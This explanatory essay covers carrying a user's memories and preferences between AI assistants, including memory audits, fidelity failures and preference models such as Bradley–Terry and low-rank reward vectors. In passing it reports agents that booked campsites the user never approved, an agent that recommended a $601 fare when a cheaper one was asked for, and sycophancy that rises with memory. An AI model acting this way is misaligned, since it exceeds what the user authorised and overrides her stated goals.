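# Carrying a user's preferences and memories between competing AI agents

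## What is carried from one agent to another, and what counts as faithful

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a product built around a large language model, a neural network that reads and generates text. Besides answering questions, these assistants increasingly work as agents that search, book, buy and write files for a user. Over months of use, an assistant builds up a record of details about its user, such as her job, current projects and preferences. That record is normally stored in one company's product, but people change products, and an assistant may have to deal with agents that work for somebody else. Can a second agent take over that record, read it correctly, and act on it as the user would want?

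### Memory and the context window

Memory here means what an assistant stores about a user outside the model's weights and uses in later conversations. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training, which are the same for every user and don't change in an ordinary conversation. The model can take in only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) points out that this window is only temporary working space. As a user's history grows, replaying all of it on every turn becomes slow, then expensive, and eventually impossible. So the product saves selected text elsewhere and puts parts of it back into the window when they seem useful.

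The first version of ChatGPT's memory was very simple. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the instructions that the model received at the start of each conversation. According to them, whatever the model wrote to a tool called "bio" would appear in its context in future conversations. A note that the user has a toddler who loves jellyfish would thus become a line of text ahead of the user's next question. The current system can draw on more sources. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among them, and warns that memory does not keep every detail. Much of this material is ordinary language, which matters for portability because another company's model can at least read it.

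The main assistants gained memory within about nineteen months of each other. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small portion of users on 13 February 2024, and the company's later post *Dreaming* dates the launch to April of that year. Google's Gemini began to recall past chats on 13 February 2025 (Citron, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, 2025), though BGR noted that paying subscribers had received some memory features the previous November. Anthropic's Claude followed on 11 September 2025, at first for Team and Enterprise customers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) distinguished this automatic memory from an August feature that looked up past chats only on request. Individual paying subscribers got the automatic memory that October, according to Axios'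 *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025).

The writer is the model that creates the stored record, and the reader is the model that later uses it. As long as a user stays with one assistant and the company doesn't change the model, the same model fills both roles, and its usual phrasing and abbreviations do little harm. Switching assistants splits the roles between two models, and so does a routine upgrade, which is the case Goyal and Ray study. After an upgrade, the new model has to use notes it did not write, and no error message appears if it misreads them.

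### What a profile contains

Surveys usually classify memory using terms from psychology. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) separates episodic memory (what happened), semantic memory (facts and concepts, including preferences) and procedural memory (how to act). *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) groups dialogue history and user preferences as "factual memory". For an agent that inherits another agent's record, a simpler division is more useful. A fact describes the user's situation, such as that she owns a coffee shop. An event happened at a particular time, such as her flight to Singapore in July. A standing instruction tells the assistant how to behave, such as never to mention a certain person again. A preference is what the user would choose or want done in a given context, whether she stated it or the assistant inferred it from her behaviour.

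These categories overlap, especially events and preferences. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, after which the system may store "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". That preference is an inference from the three corrections, probably a sound one, but an agent that receives only the preference cannot check it.

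A profile is the full set of preferences and memories about one user that one agent passes to another. In an invented example, Maya's assistant stores four entries about how she likes to travel.

| Entry | Where it came from | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers aisle seats | The assistant's inference from two bookings | None |
| No flights before 9 a.m. | Maya's own statement; she is recovering from surgery | Lasts until March; sensitive |
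| Will pay up to $600 | The assistant's inference | None |
| Keep answers short | Maya's own statement | For chat only |

Only the first column looks like a list of preferences, and a careless transfer would carry only that column. The new agent would then have four rules that all appear equally firm, permanent and general, although two are guesses, one expires and one has nothing to do with booking flights. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on portable memory, calls for any standard to include the kind of information in the other columns. Under its proposal, a standard would separate the user's own declarations from a model's inferences and record each entry's provenance (who stated or inferred it, when, and from what evidence), uncertainty and period of validity.

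The surgery entry is the most awkward of the four to transfer because it contains a rule, a reason and an end date, and any of these can be lost separately. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, states that Claude does not store health topics by default. Under such a default, the 9 a.m. rule may be stored without the surgery. An agent that reads only the rule cannot tell whether it reflects a medical constraint or a dislike of early mornings, and might reasonably book a cheaper flight at 8.30. Including the reason prevents that mistake but tells another company about Maya's health.

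According to the same announcement, Claude's chat memory is now also the memory of Cowork, the product users give whole tasks to. Maya's instruction to "keep answers short", which she gave with chat in mind, can therefore reach an agent that is drafting her insurance claim, where brevity might cost her money.

### Two senses of "competing"

Agents can compete in two ways. In the first, they are rival products. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) explains one such switch to readers of Engadget. A user who makes it wants the new assistant to have the information the old one had. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for her custom, but both assistants have the same principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for). She wants the transfer to be as complete and exact as possible, perhaps with a few things left behind for privacy.

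In the second sense, the parties the agents work for want different things. Suppose Maya's assistant buys her ticket from an airline's sales agent. She benefits if that agent learns about the aisle seat and the 9 a.m. limit, since it can then offer flights she would take, but she loses if it learns about the $600. The closer that figure is to her true maximum, the more the airline can charge without losing the sale. A copy that would be ideal for a rival assistant may therefore be one she should withhold from the airline.

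### How an error in the profile becomes an error in the goal

Alignment research asks how to make an AI system pursue what people actually want. Personal agents raise the question for one person at a time, and Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, give it a compact form. They describe an ordinary agent by a policy *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *h*ₜ): the probability that it takes action *a* at time *t*, given the state *s* of the outside world and the agent's own internal state *h*. A personalised agent has a further input, the preferences *p*ᵤ of user *u*:

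*π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *p*ᵤ)

An agent has no direct access to *p*ᵤ, however, so it computes an estimate, *p̂*ᵤ = *p*(*D*ᵤ), from the data *D*ᵤ collected about the user. Ideally it then picks the policy with the highest expected value of *R*ᵤ, a score for how well the resulting course of events satisfies her. It makes this choice using the estimate, although her satisfaction depends on what she really wants.

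On the day Maya changes assistants, the new one has had no conversations with her, so *D*ᵤ consists of only the profile and her current request. An error in the profile leads to an error in *p̂*ᵤ, which then affects what the agent tries to achieve. A more capable agent doesn't fix this, because it is just better at finding the option that the wrong estimate ranks first.

An example in *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) resembles Maya's third entry. A user asks for the most affordable airfare to Chicago. With access to her data, the agent finds three emails about finance, infers that she would be willing to pay more, and recommends a $601 business-class ticket although a $91 ticket is available. This one example shows that a guess about willingness to pay can override the user's stated goal, but not how often that happens. In a campsite case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026),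 an assistant had offered to book sites automatically as they became available, and the user never accepted. With only that offer in memory, all three agents in the test booked sites.

A new assistant keeps learning, so it should correct bad entries when the user notices the errors they cause. Xu and colleagues describe a loop in which the results of each action supply new evidence and improve the estimate. If Maya dislikes aisle seats, she will complain after the first flight. But if the assistant shows her only fares near $600, she never sees the cheaper ones and buys without complaint. Her purchase then looks like new evidence that the entry was correct.

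### Fidelity at three stages

Fidelity is how well a transferred profile reflects what the user wants, and the old assistant's file is only evidence of that. The distinction between fidelity and exact copying matters because exact copying is easier to test. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) proposes a file format that preserves every record byte for byte during a transfer, even record types the receiving system doesn't recognize. This is valuable, but it would preserve false entries too. An exact copy can also become outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July, which the system has to rewrite once the trip is over. Maya's 9 a.m. rule will also need rewriting in March.

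Fidelity can fail in what the writer records, how the reader interprets it, or what the agent then does. Any one of these stages can fail while the other two work.

A memory can be wrong from the moment it is recorded. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* describes a case in which an assistant makes a suggestion and the user, instead of accepting, asks when her passport expires. LangMem, a memory tool for agents, still stores the suggestion as her choice. Another agent that understood this entry and followed it exactly would be doing something she never asked for. The entry about Maya's aisle seats may be wrong in the same way, if aisle seats were the only ones left on both flights.

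Interpretation includes which entries the reader finds, as well as how it understands them. In another case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, a system called A-Mem kept the original conversation, including the assistant's suggestion about returning goods and the user's response. But when the user later asked about returning four scarves, neither message was among the five memories the system retrieved. The opposite fault is to apply an entry too widely. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes agents that treat stored memory as a general guide to pleasing the user and apply it to unrelated tasks. In its tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user when the task calls for balance, the average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and between roughly 37.5% and 44.9% with it. The stored beliefs may have been accurate, but the agents wrongly assumed that the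 user wanted them confirmed.

Failures to act on a preference are harder to isolate, because an agent that ignores a preference may have forgotten it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) therefore tested each of 1,000 preferences twice. A "Know" question asked for the preference directly, such as whether the user has seasonal allergies. An "Act" question set a task in which the preference ought to matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. An answer passed the "Act" test only if it took better account of the preference than the same model's answer without memory. Even the best of the 16 systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall, and results were worst for health and medical preferences.

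Only part of that gap is a failure to act. Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which Mem0, one of the stronger memory systems, had passed the Know test but failed the Act test, and gave the model progressively more help. In 30.7% of cases, the model succeeded once it was given the original conversation, so the fault lay in retrieval. In another 53.0%, it succeeded only when the researchers stated the preference outright, so it had failed to infer the preference from the conversation. The remaining 16.2% are true failures to act, since the model was told the preference and still did not use it. Evidently, a system can find and understand a preference when answering one question but miss it when answering a different kind of question.

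That experiment ran Mem0 on GPT-4o-mini, which is now well out of date, and newer systems do better. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Adherence still trails recall by 11.5 points, but the two were tested separately, unlike in Feng and colleagues' paired tests, so we can't infer from the gap how often ChatGPT recalls a preference and then disregards it.

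An agent can also act correctly after a bad transfer. Some systems in the Know and Act experiment passed the behavioural test despite failing to recall a preference, and an agent might seat Maya on the aisle only because no other seat was free. Each stage therefore needs its own check. For her 9 a.m. rule, one would check whether the transferred file includes the March date, ask the new assistant in February and again in April whether she can take a 7.40 flight, and then let it book a trip and look at the departure time.

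## How an assistant builds its record of a user

Moving Maya's March date to a new assistant depends first on whether the old one saved it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all turn conversations into stored text, either as saved entries or as a summary. A saved entry is a separate note, such as "User is learning Python", that the user can read and delete on its own. A summary condenses many conversations into one text, which the system rewrites as new conversations arrive. The assistants can also search old chats when a question calls for it, which needs no separate record.

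### From a message to a stored entry

ChatGPT's memory began with saved entries. According to OpenAI, the model wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. It wrote a sentence and sent it to the "bio" tool, which could add, change or delete an entry. The entry then stayed unchanged until the user or a later conversation updated it. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes an explanation that these memories often went stale, depended on users to update them, and could contradict one another.

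Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also had a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming. It goes through past chats, picks up details the user mentioned only in passing, and revises the record of the user over time. The version OpenAI released in June 2026 can replace the old list, although OpenAI lets some users switch back.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a legacy version of Claude's memory that condensed a user's chats into one synthesis every 24 hours. The current version saves separate topics while the user is still chatting, so if she mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude has the new date at the start of her next conversation. Each topic is a short file that she can open and edit. Chat search, Claude's original memory feature, is still separate and is for paying users.

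Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* separates what users provide, including their instructions, from what Gemini generates, including chat summaries and "personalized insights". According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, users can type an instruction into the settings or ask Gemini in a chat to remember something. Gemini can also learn from past chats without being asked, and the setting for this was on by default when Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* announced its arrival in Canada. By late October 2026, Google had added a "Memory summary" setting to its privacy pages. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* similarly describes a profile in the business version where users state their name, role and industry, while the system infers their location and style preferences.

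Some information never enters the record. Claude refuses to save financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. If a user allows it to save health topics in February, it will not go back and add a surgery they mentioned in January.

The products also differ in when they put stored text back into the context window. Claude's legacy synthesis went into every new conversation outside a project. ChatGPT looks for relevant details when they seem likely to improve a response, and may use them before it starts to answer, for example by adding the user's diet to a restaurant search. Each Claude project has its own memory, which is not available in other chats. The same assistant can therefore have different information about Maya in two chats on the same day.

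### What ChatGPT saved without a request

The providers' pages describe how memory should work. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually stored about 80 regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States. These users had obtained their records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them for research. The researchers searched the files for successful calls to the bio tool and traced each one to the user message before it. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 users. The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 user messages, so even in those conversations only about one message in eleven led to a new entry.

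To see who initiated the entries, Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". Only 84 of the 2,050 cases (4%) contained an explicit request, and ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. A word search will miss some requests, and the terms the paper lists are English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, had GPT-5 label a much larger set of entries and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. Both results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a help page that describes saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI's main help page is more accurate because it adds that ChatGPT may save useful context itself.

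Dash and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the entries. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing the kinds of data that the law specially protects, most often health data. More than half of the users had at least one entry with specially protected data. These figures are rough, because the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

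GPT-4o also labelled 52% of entries as containing psychological information, and its agreement with the annotators was much higher here, at 93%. Of those entries, 73% expressed desires, which include preferences, wishes and goals. These made up almost two-fifths of everything ChatGPT had saved, and they are the part of the record another agent would act on.

### How much of the record the users had said

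Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said. The number is easy to misread as the share of entries that are true. It is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history. The researchers measured this overlap against four bodies of text, each larger than the last:

| Text compared with the entry | Average overlap |
|---|---|
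| The message that triggered it | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the same conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier entries from that conversation | 70% |
| The user's full history, including all earlier entries | 84% |

Part of the increase is real, because users often mention a fact long before ChatGPT saves it. But a longer text also contains more words of every kind, and the two largest bodies of text include ChatGPT's own earlier entries. An entry can therefore count as support for a later one, even if the earlier entry was wrong.

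In a second test in the paper, GPT-4o compared each entry with the full history and rated how well the history supported it, from 5 for "directly stated" down to 1 for "unsupported or contradicted". It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

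Some entries with low scores were probably correct. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT then saved the user's name. The entry got the lowest rating because GPT-4o could not see the file. Other low-scoring entries went beyond what the user had said. One user asked for a more interesting occupation than travel writer for somebody, and ChatGPT recorded that the person was now "a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The user's message doesn't mention fashion, so the job most likely came from ChatGPT's reply.

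Inferred entries can be harder to spot. When a user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels through diet, which is a reasonable inference. From "Give me bands like Nirvana" it inferred "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated that as weakly supported, since the user might have been choosing a present. The word-overlap test could easily have passed it, because "Nirvana" is in the message and "user likes" may well occur in some earlier entry. Nothing in the entry's wording distinguishes it from a preference the user had stated.

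Other models can learn to make similar entries. Dash and colleagues showed open models ten examples of ChatGPT's entries and asked them to predict what it would save from other messages. Human raters found about 84% of the best model's predictions very similar to the real entries. This suggests that a rival assistant with access to the original conversations could build much the same list. The researchers also trained the models to reword messages to reveal less about the sender, which gives the assistant less to record. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting.

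Garimella's sample is larger and more international, with about 1,200 donated exports. Of these, 766 contained saved memories, 12,112 in total, so more than a third of the donors had none to transfer. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and warns that the labels need manual checking. About 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works, which is mostly what a new assistant would need. Others need careful review before anyone copies them. Twenty-three were medical records, some with drug names and doses, and one held the username and password from a student's database homework. Another 703 entries, or 5.8%, identified other people, such as users' children, spouses and colleagues, so a user who moves her own profile may also move information about them.

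Both audits examined saved entries, which are now ChatGPT's legacy system. Their percentages may not apply to a process that rewrites a summary from many chats, because it could make more or fewer inferences.

### Which inferences users accept

Neither audit asked users whether the entries were right. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, put a similar question to 18 ChatGPT users in the United States. Their tool extracts facts from a person's exported chats, draws inferences from them, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 inferences about themselves. They chose about half of these, and the tool selected the others from the remaining inferences, taking those it scored as most sensitive. The results therefore show how people react to such inferences, but don't measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's own memory.

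Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and about 16% as inaccurate. The mistakes often came from text that was not about the user. One person had pasted in a job description, and the tool recorded a detail from it as a fact about that person. Another had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the tool recorded an interest in acting. A third objected that the tool had turned a single request into a habit: "Like, I only asked you one time." In all these cases the evidence was in the chat, so a comparison with the text, like the one Dash and colleagues made, might have found nothing wrong. Such errors happen without bad intent, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness to plant an entry.

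Whether people accepted an inference did not depend only on its accuracy. Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. Comfort also depended on who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. The study did not cover rival assistants. Participants trusted the platform largely because they had chosen to deal with it, so they might be more comfortable with a rival they had also chosen than with those outside tools.

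Monteiro and colleagues found that participants wanted to correct some inferences, restrict others and let some expire. Participants decided what to do with each inference by looking at the messages it was based on.

### What a copied list leaves out

Maya would have more trouble doing the same with a list of saved entries. Suppose she pasted a booking confirmation into a chat to ask about baggage, and months later pasted another to ask about a connection. Both showed an aisle seat, and her assistant saved "Prefers aisle seats". She now copies the list into a rival product.

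The confirmations don't come with it. When OpenAI launched memory, it said that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". Dash and colleagues could trace memories to their source messages only because the full data export records which message led to each call to the bio tool. The full export doesn't help if Maya has deleted the chats, because both ChatGPT and the current version of Claude keep an entry after its source chat is deleted. Claude's legacy synthesis dropped material from deleted chats. Without the confirmations, the new agent can't tell that Maya never said anything about seats.

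The entry has no confidence level either, whereas Monteiro and colleagues' tool gives each inference a percentage, such as 78% for the guess that a user feels pressure to work while ill. Maya's entry also has no date. If she took both flights while recovering from surgery, she may have wanted the aisle only so she could get up easily, and the preference should lapse in March along with the 9 a.m. rule. Dreaming might eventually revise the entry inside ChatGPT, but it can't revise a copy that Maya has already given to another company.

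Finally, the old assistant may have chosen her seats well by using information that was never on the list. It could have searched a chat in which she complained about a middle seat, or read the airline's messages in her email. With Gemini, the same fact may be in both places, so Google tells users who want it forgotten to delete the chats and disconnect the app. Maya can't fully reconstruct what influenced the assistant, because ChatGPT's memory summary omits some details and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

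The difference matters when an airline charges $40 for an aisle seat. An assistant that can still open the two confirmations could check whether Maya has ever paid extra for one and, if she hasn't, ask her first. The new assistant has only the three words, so it may well pay the fee without asking.

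## Preferences stored as numbers

The words "Prefers aisle seats" don't show how much Maya would pay for one. A number could, and many research systems store preferences that way. Xu and colleagues list reward vectors and embeddings, along with plain text, among the forms a preference can take. To get the numbers, a system usually offers the user two options, records which one she picks, and infers how much she values each. This can capture tastes that she would struggle to put into words. But the numbers are hard to move to another agent because, unlike a sentence, they have meaning only inside the system that produced them.

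### From choices to utilities

The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a utility *u*, a number for how much the user values it. The probability that she picks option *a* over option *b* is then

*P*(*a* over *b*) = σ(*k*(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)))

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability. Two options of equal utility each have a one-half chance of being chosen. The constant *k* measures how consistently she chooses. When *k* is large, she nearly always takes the option she values more, and when it is close to zero, she picks almost at random. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make her recorded choices most probable. Developers of language models use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward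 model to give answers scores that predict those comparisons, then trains the assistant to write high-scoring answers.

Choices alone don't determine *u*. Suppose Maya takes *a* over *b* nine times in ten. A utility gap of 1.1 with *k* = 2 predicts this, and so does a gap of 2.2 with *k* = 1, because both give σ(2.2), or about 0.90. More choices won't show which is right, since the formula uses only the product of *k* and the gap. Many papers, including *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), leave *k* out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Adding 10 to every utility also leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between two utilities, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains for rewards.

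Rescaling leaves the order of the options unchanged, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat this kind of ambiguity as harmless in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their reasoning holds within one system, but the scale can matter when a second system adds the imported numbers to its own. The assistant in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) chooses which stored notes to use by adding a personal score to a relevance score. If an import doubled the personal scores, the user's past habits would count twice as much relative to relevance, and the assistant might use different notes.

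Money is a common unit. If a model assigns utilities to a dollar and to a later departure, their ratio doesn't depend on *k*, so one system can pass it to another as a price. Finding that price is harder. Suppose Maya picks a $420 flight at 10 a.m. over a $380 flight at 7 a.m. If she chose carefully and the flights were otherwise alike, the later departure is worth at least $40 to her. It could be worth $45 or $300, and only a later departure that she turned down as too expensive would set an upper limit.

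An assistant also can't tell from the choice that her reason is temporary. In February, she would make the same booking whether she was recovering from surgery or had a lasting dislike of early mornings, so the utility would be the same. Her choices after March would make the reason clear, but by then a new assistant may have spent weeks acting on the wrong one.

### What behaviour leaves open

Bradley–Terry can infer people's preferences from their choices only because it assumes that people tend to choose what they value more. If we reverse the sign of *k* and of every utility, the two changes cancel and each predicted probability stays the same. Maya's bookings are therefore equally consistent with her liking later flights and usually booking them, or liking early flights and usually booking later ones by mistake. Researchers exclude the second explanation by requiring *k* to be positive,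 which is sensible but can't be justified from the bookings alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general version. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which is how she turns wants into actions, including her biases. An observer sees only her policy π, which is what she does in each situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. Even an agent that could predict everything Maya will do would not know what she wants. If the agent picked a compatible *R* and maximised it, it could not rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

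An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and most of the paper is about why that fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd explanations come out about as short as any can be:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave as she does.
- She wants exactly whatever she does, and succeeds every time.
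- She wants the reverse of whatever she does, and fails every time.

Simplicity also can't distinguish the true explanation from its mirror image, in which both her wants and her planning are reversed, because the reversal adds almost nothing to the program's length. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, based on the argument that a realistic planner must contain a lot of detail about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

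One reply is that people work out each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what it is reasonable to want and how people go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let a machine infer the rest from data. Requiring *k* to be positive is one such assumption. It is too crude by itself, because Bradley–Terry treats mistakes as random and people repeat many of their mistakes.

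Another reply is to learn the planner too. Armstrong and Mindermann point to an early attempt that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. This weakens the assumption of rationality without removing it, since the result still depends partly on the starting point. A third option is to ask Maya. An assistant would learn more from "I'm recovering from surgery" than from another ten bookings, provided it assumes that she is sincere and understands her own reasons. Even then, people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

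Two companies can easily make different assumptions about Maya's mistakes, though neither is likely to conclude that she wants the opposite of everything she buys. If one treats the $420 booking as a considered decision and the other as a hurried mistake, they will store different utilities from the same evidence, and no one can tell from the number alone which assumption produced it.

### Learning a person from a few choices

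Nobody could make enough comparisons to give a separate utility to every possible answer or flight. Personalised reward models get round this by describing all options with the same few features. The model first turns an answer into an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers that represents the text inside that model. It then reduces the embedding to a handful of features φ and gives each user *u* a weight on each one. Her list of weights, *w*ᵤ, is a user vector, and her score for an answer *x* is the weighted sum

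*r*ᵤ(*x*) = *w*ᵤ · φ(*x*)

Suppose the first feature measures detail and the second formality, and an answer has features (3, 1). A user with weights (1, −2) likes detail and dislikes formality twice as strongly, so her score for the answer is 1 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. Real systems learn their features from data, and the features usually have no names. Researchers call these models low-rank because a few features generate the table of every user's score for every answer.

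The developer first fits the features to many people's choices and then freezes them. A new user's choices then have to determine only her own weights, a step that is ordinary logistic regression and needs little data. Three groups published this design in March and April 2025: Bose and colleagues; Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*; and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Two later papers used PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot answers rated by 1,500 people in 75 countries. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) measured how much the personal weights improve predictions. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked PRISM's participants to try a model trained on their ratings.

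| Study | What it learns about each user | Evidence from each user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Weights on 32 features | 10 choices | Predicted about 70% of simulated users' choices |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Weights on a few base reward functions | 15 choices | 28 real users preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time |
| Eldagla and colleagues | How her weights differ from everyone's | 5 to 50 choices | Never predicted new users better than everyone's weights did |
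| Kirk and colleagues | Weights that mix shared embeddings into ten "soft tokens" | About 45 ratings | Real users liked it only marginally more than a model trained on everyone's ratings |

The 70% figure comes from artificial raters. Barreto and colleagues gave each rater a like or dislike for 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length, so a weighted sum describes these raters exactly. It may describe real people less well. Still, given the same ten choices in their prompts, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now well out of date, predicted no better than chance.

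Shenfeld and colleagues tested their system with real people. It picks the questions whose answers will most reduce its uncertainty about a user's preferences, and in simulations 15 such questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones. Volunteers preferred its personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. They did not compare their personalized answers with answers adapted to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may come from qualities that almost everyone likes.

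Eldagla and colleagues separated these two effects. They wrote each user's weights as a population part plus a personal deviation, fitted both, and then set all the deviations to zero. On the Community Alignment dataset, with 200 users and a median of 225 choices each, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For new users, deviations learned from five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse because they fitted noise. This difference shrank towards zero with more choices. The population weights alone beat an off-the-shelf reward model by about 3 points.

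Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial tastes in the PRISM data to check whether their method had found nothing because it was poor at detecting tastes. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, so the method would have detected strong and consistent tastes of that kind in the real data. It could still have missed weaker tastes, or ones that the embeddings represent differently.

They also found a fault in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. It stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Correcting this cut accuracy on unseen choices from about 98% to about 59%. The 71% that Bose and colleagues had reported for new PRISM users with fewer than four choices each is therefore no longer reliable. In *PEBS* (2026), a single model trained on pooled choices,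 without personalization, reaches 64% on new PRISM users.

The experiment with real people had a similar result. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The personalised model placed ten soft tokens before each prompt. Soft tokens are embeddings that take the place of words, and people can't read them. This model clearly beat a prompt with a written description of the user, which used 38 times as many tokens. But the model trained on pooled ratings did nearly as well without a user vector, and the models given written descriptions had not had that training. The result is therefore weak evidence that vectors carry preferences better than text does. Some participants' tastes may also have changed in two years, which would hide part of the benefit of personalisation.

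These datasets mostly cover the wording and values of chatbot answers. A firm rule such as Maya's 9 a.m. limit is more like one of the planted tastes. A few choices might well reveal it, but only if departure time is among the features.

### Adapters

A system can also store a user's preferences as a small change to the model's weights, called an adapter. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) writes the change for user *i* as **BW**ᵢ, where all users share the matrix **B** and only **W**ᵢ is personal. Retraining even a small adapter whenever a user's tastes change takes a lot of computation, and an adapter trained on only a few of the user's choices can easily overfit.

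Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, avoid most of this cost. Each time the user prefers one answer to another, their method updates a matrix *W* in selected layers of the reward model:

*W* ← *W* + η**v**(**k**⁺ − **k**⁻)ᵀ

Here **k**⁺ and **k**⁻ are the model's internal activations for the chosen and rejected answers, η is the step size, and **v** is a direction the model already associates with high rewards. Since **v** is the same every time, the personal change in a layer is determined by the sum of the activations for everything she chose minus the sum for everything she rejected. The method predicted choices up to 5.85 percentage points more accurately than competing methods.

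The usual alternative is to paste the user's past choices into the reward model's context. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that the context described a person with exactly opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, when they should have reversed. The examples did affect the models, raising training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%, but the models had probably learned from other clues, such as the subjects a user usually asked about. A new assistant that receives Maya's old choices as text could likewise seem well informed about her while missing which option she liked.

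### Why the numbers fail in another model

Suppose the user with weights (1, −2) moves her vector to an assistant that has the same two features in the opposite order. The new assistant represents the same answer as (1, 3) and computes 1 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −5, so an answer that previously scored 1 now looks like one to avoid. If the new assistant had three features, the calculation would fail and somebody would notice, but with two it runs normally and produces a valid score.

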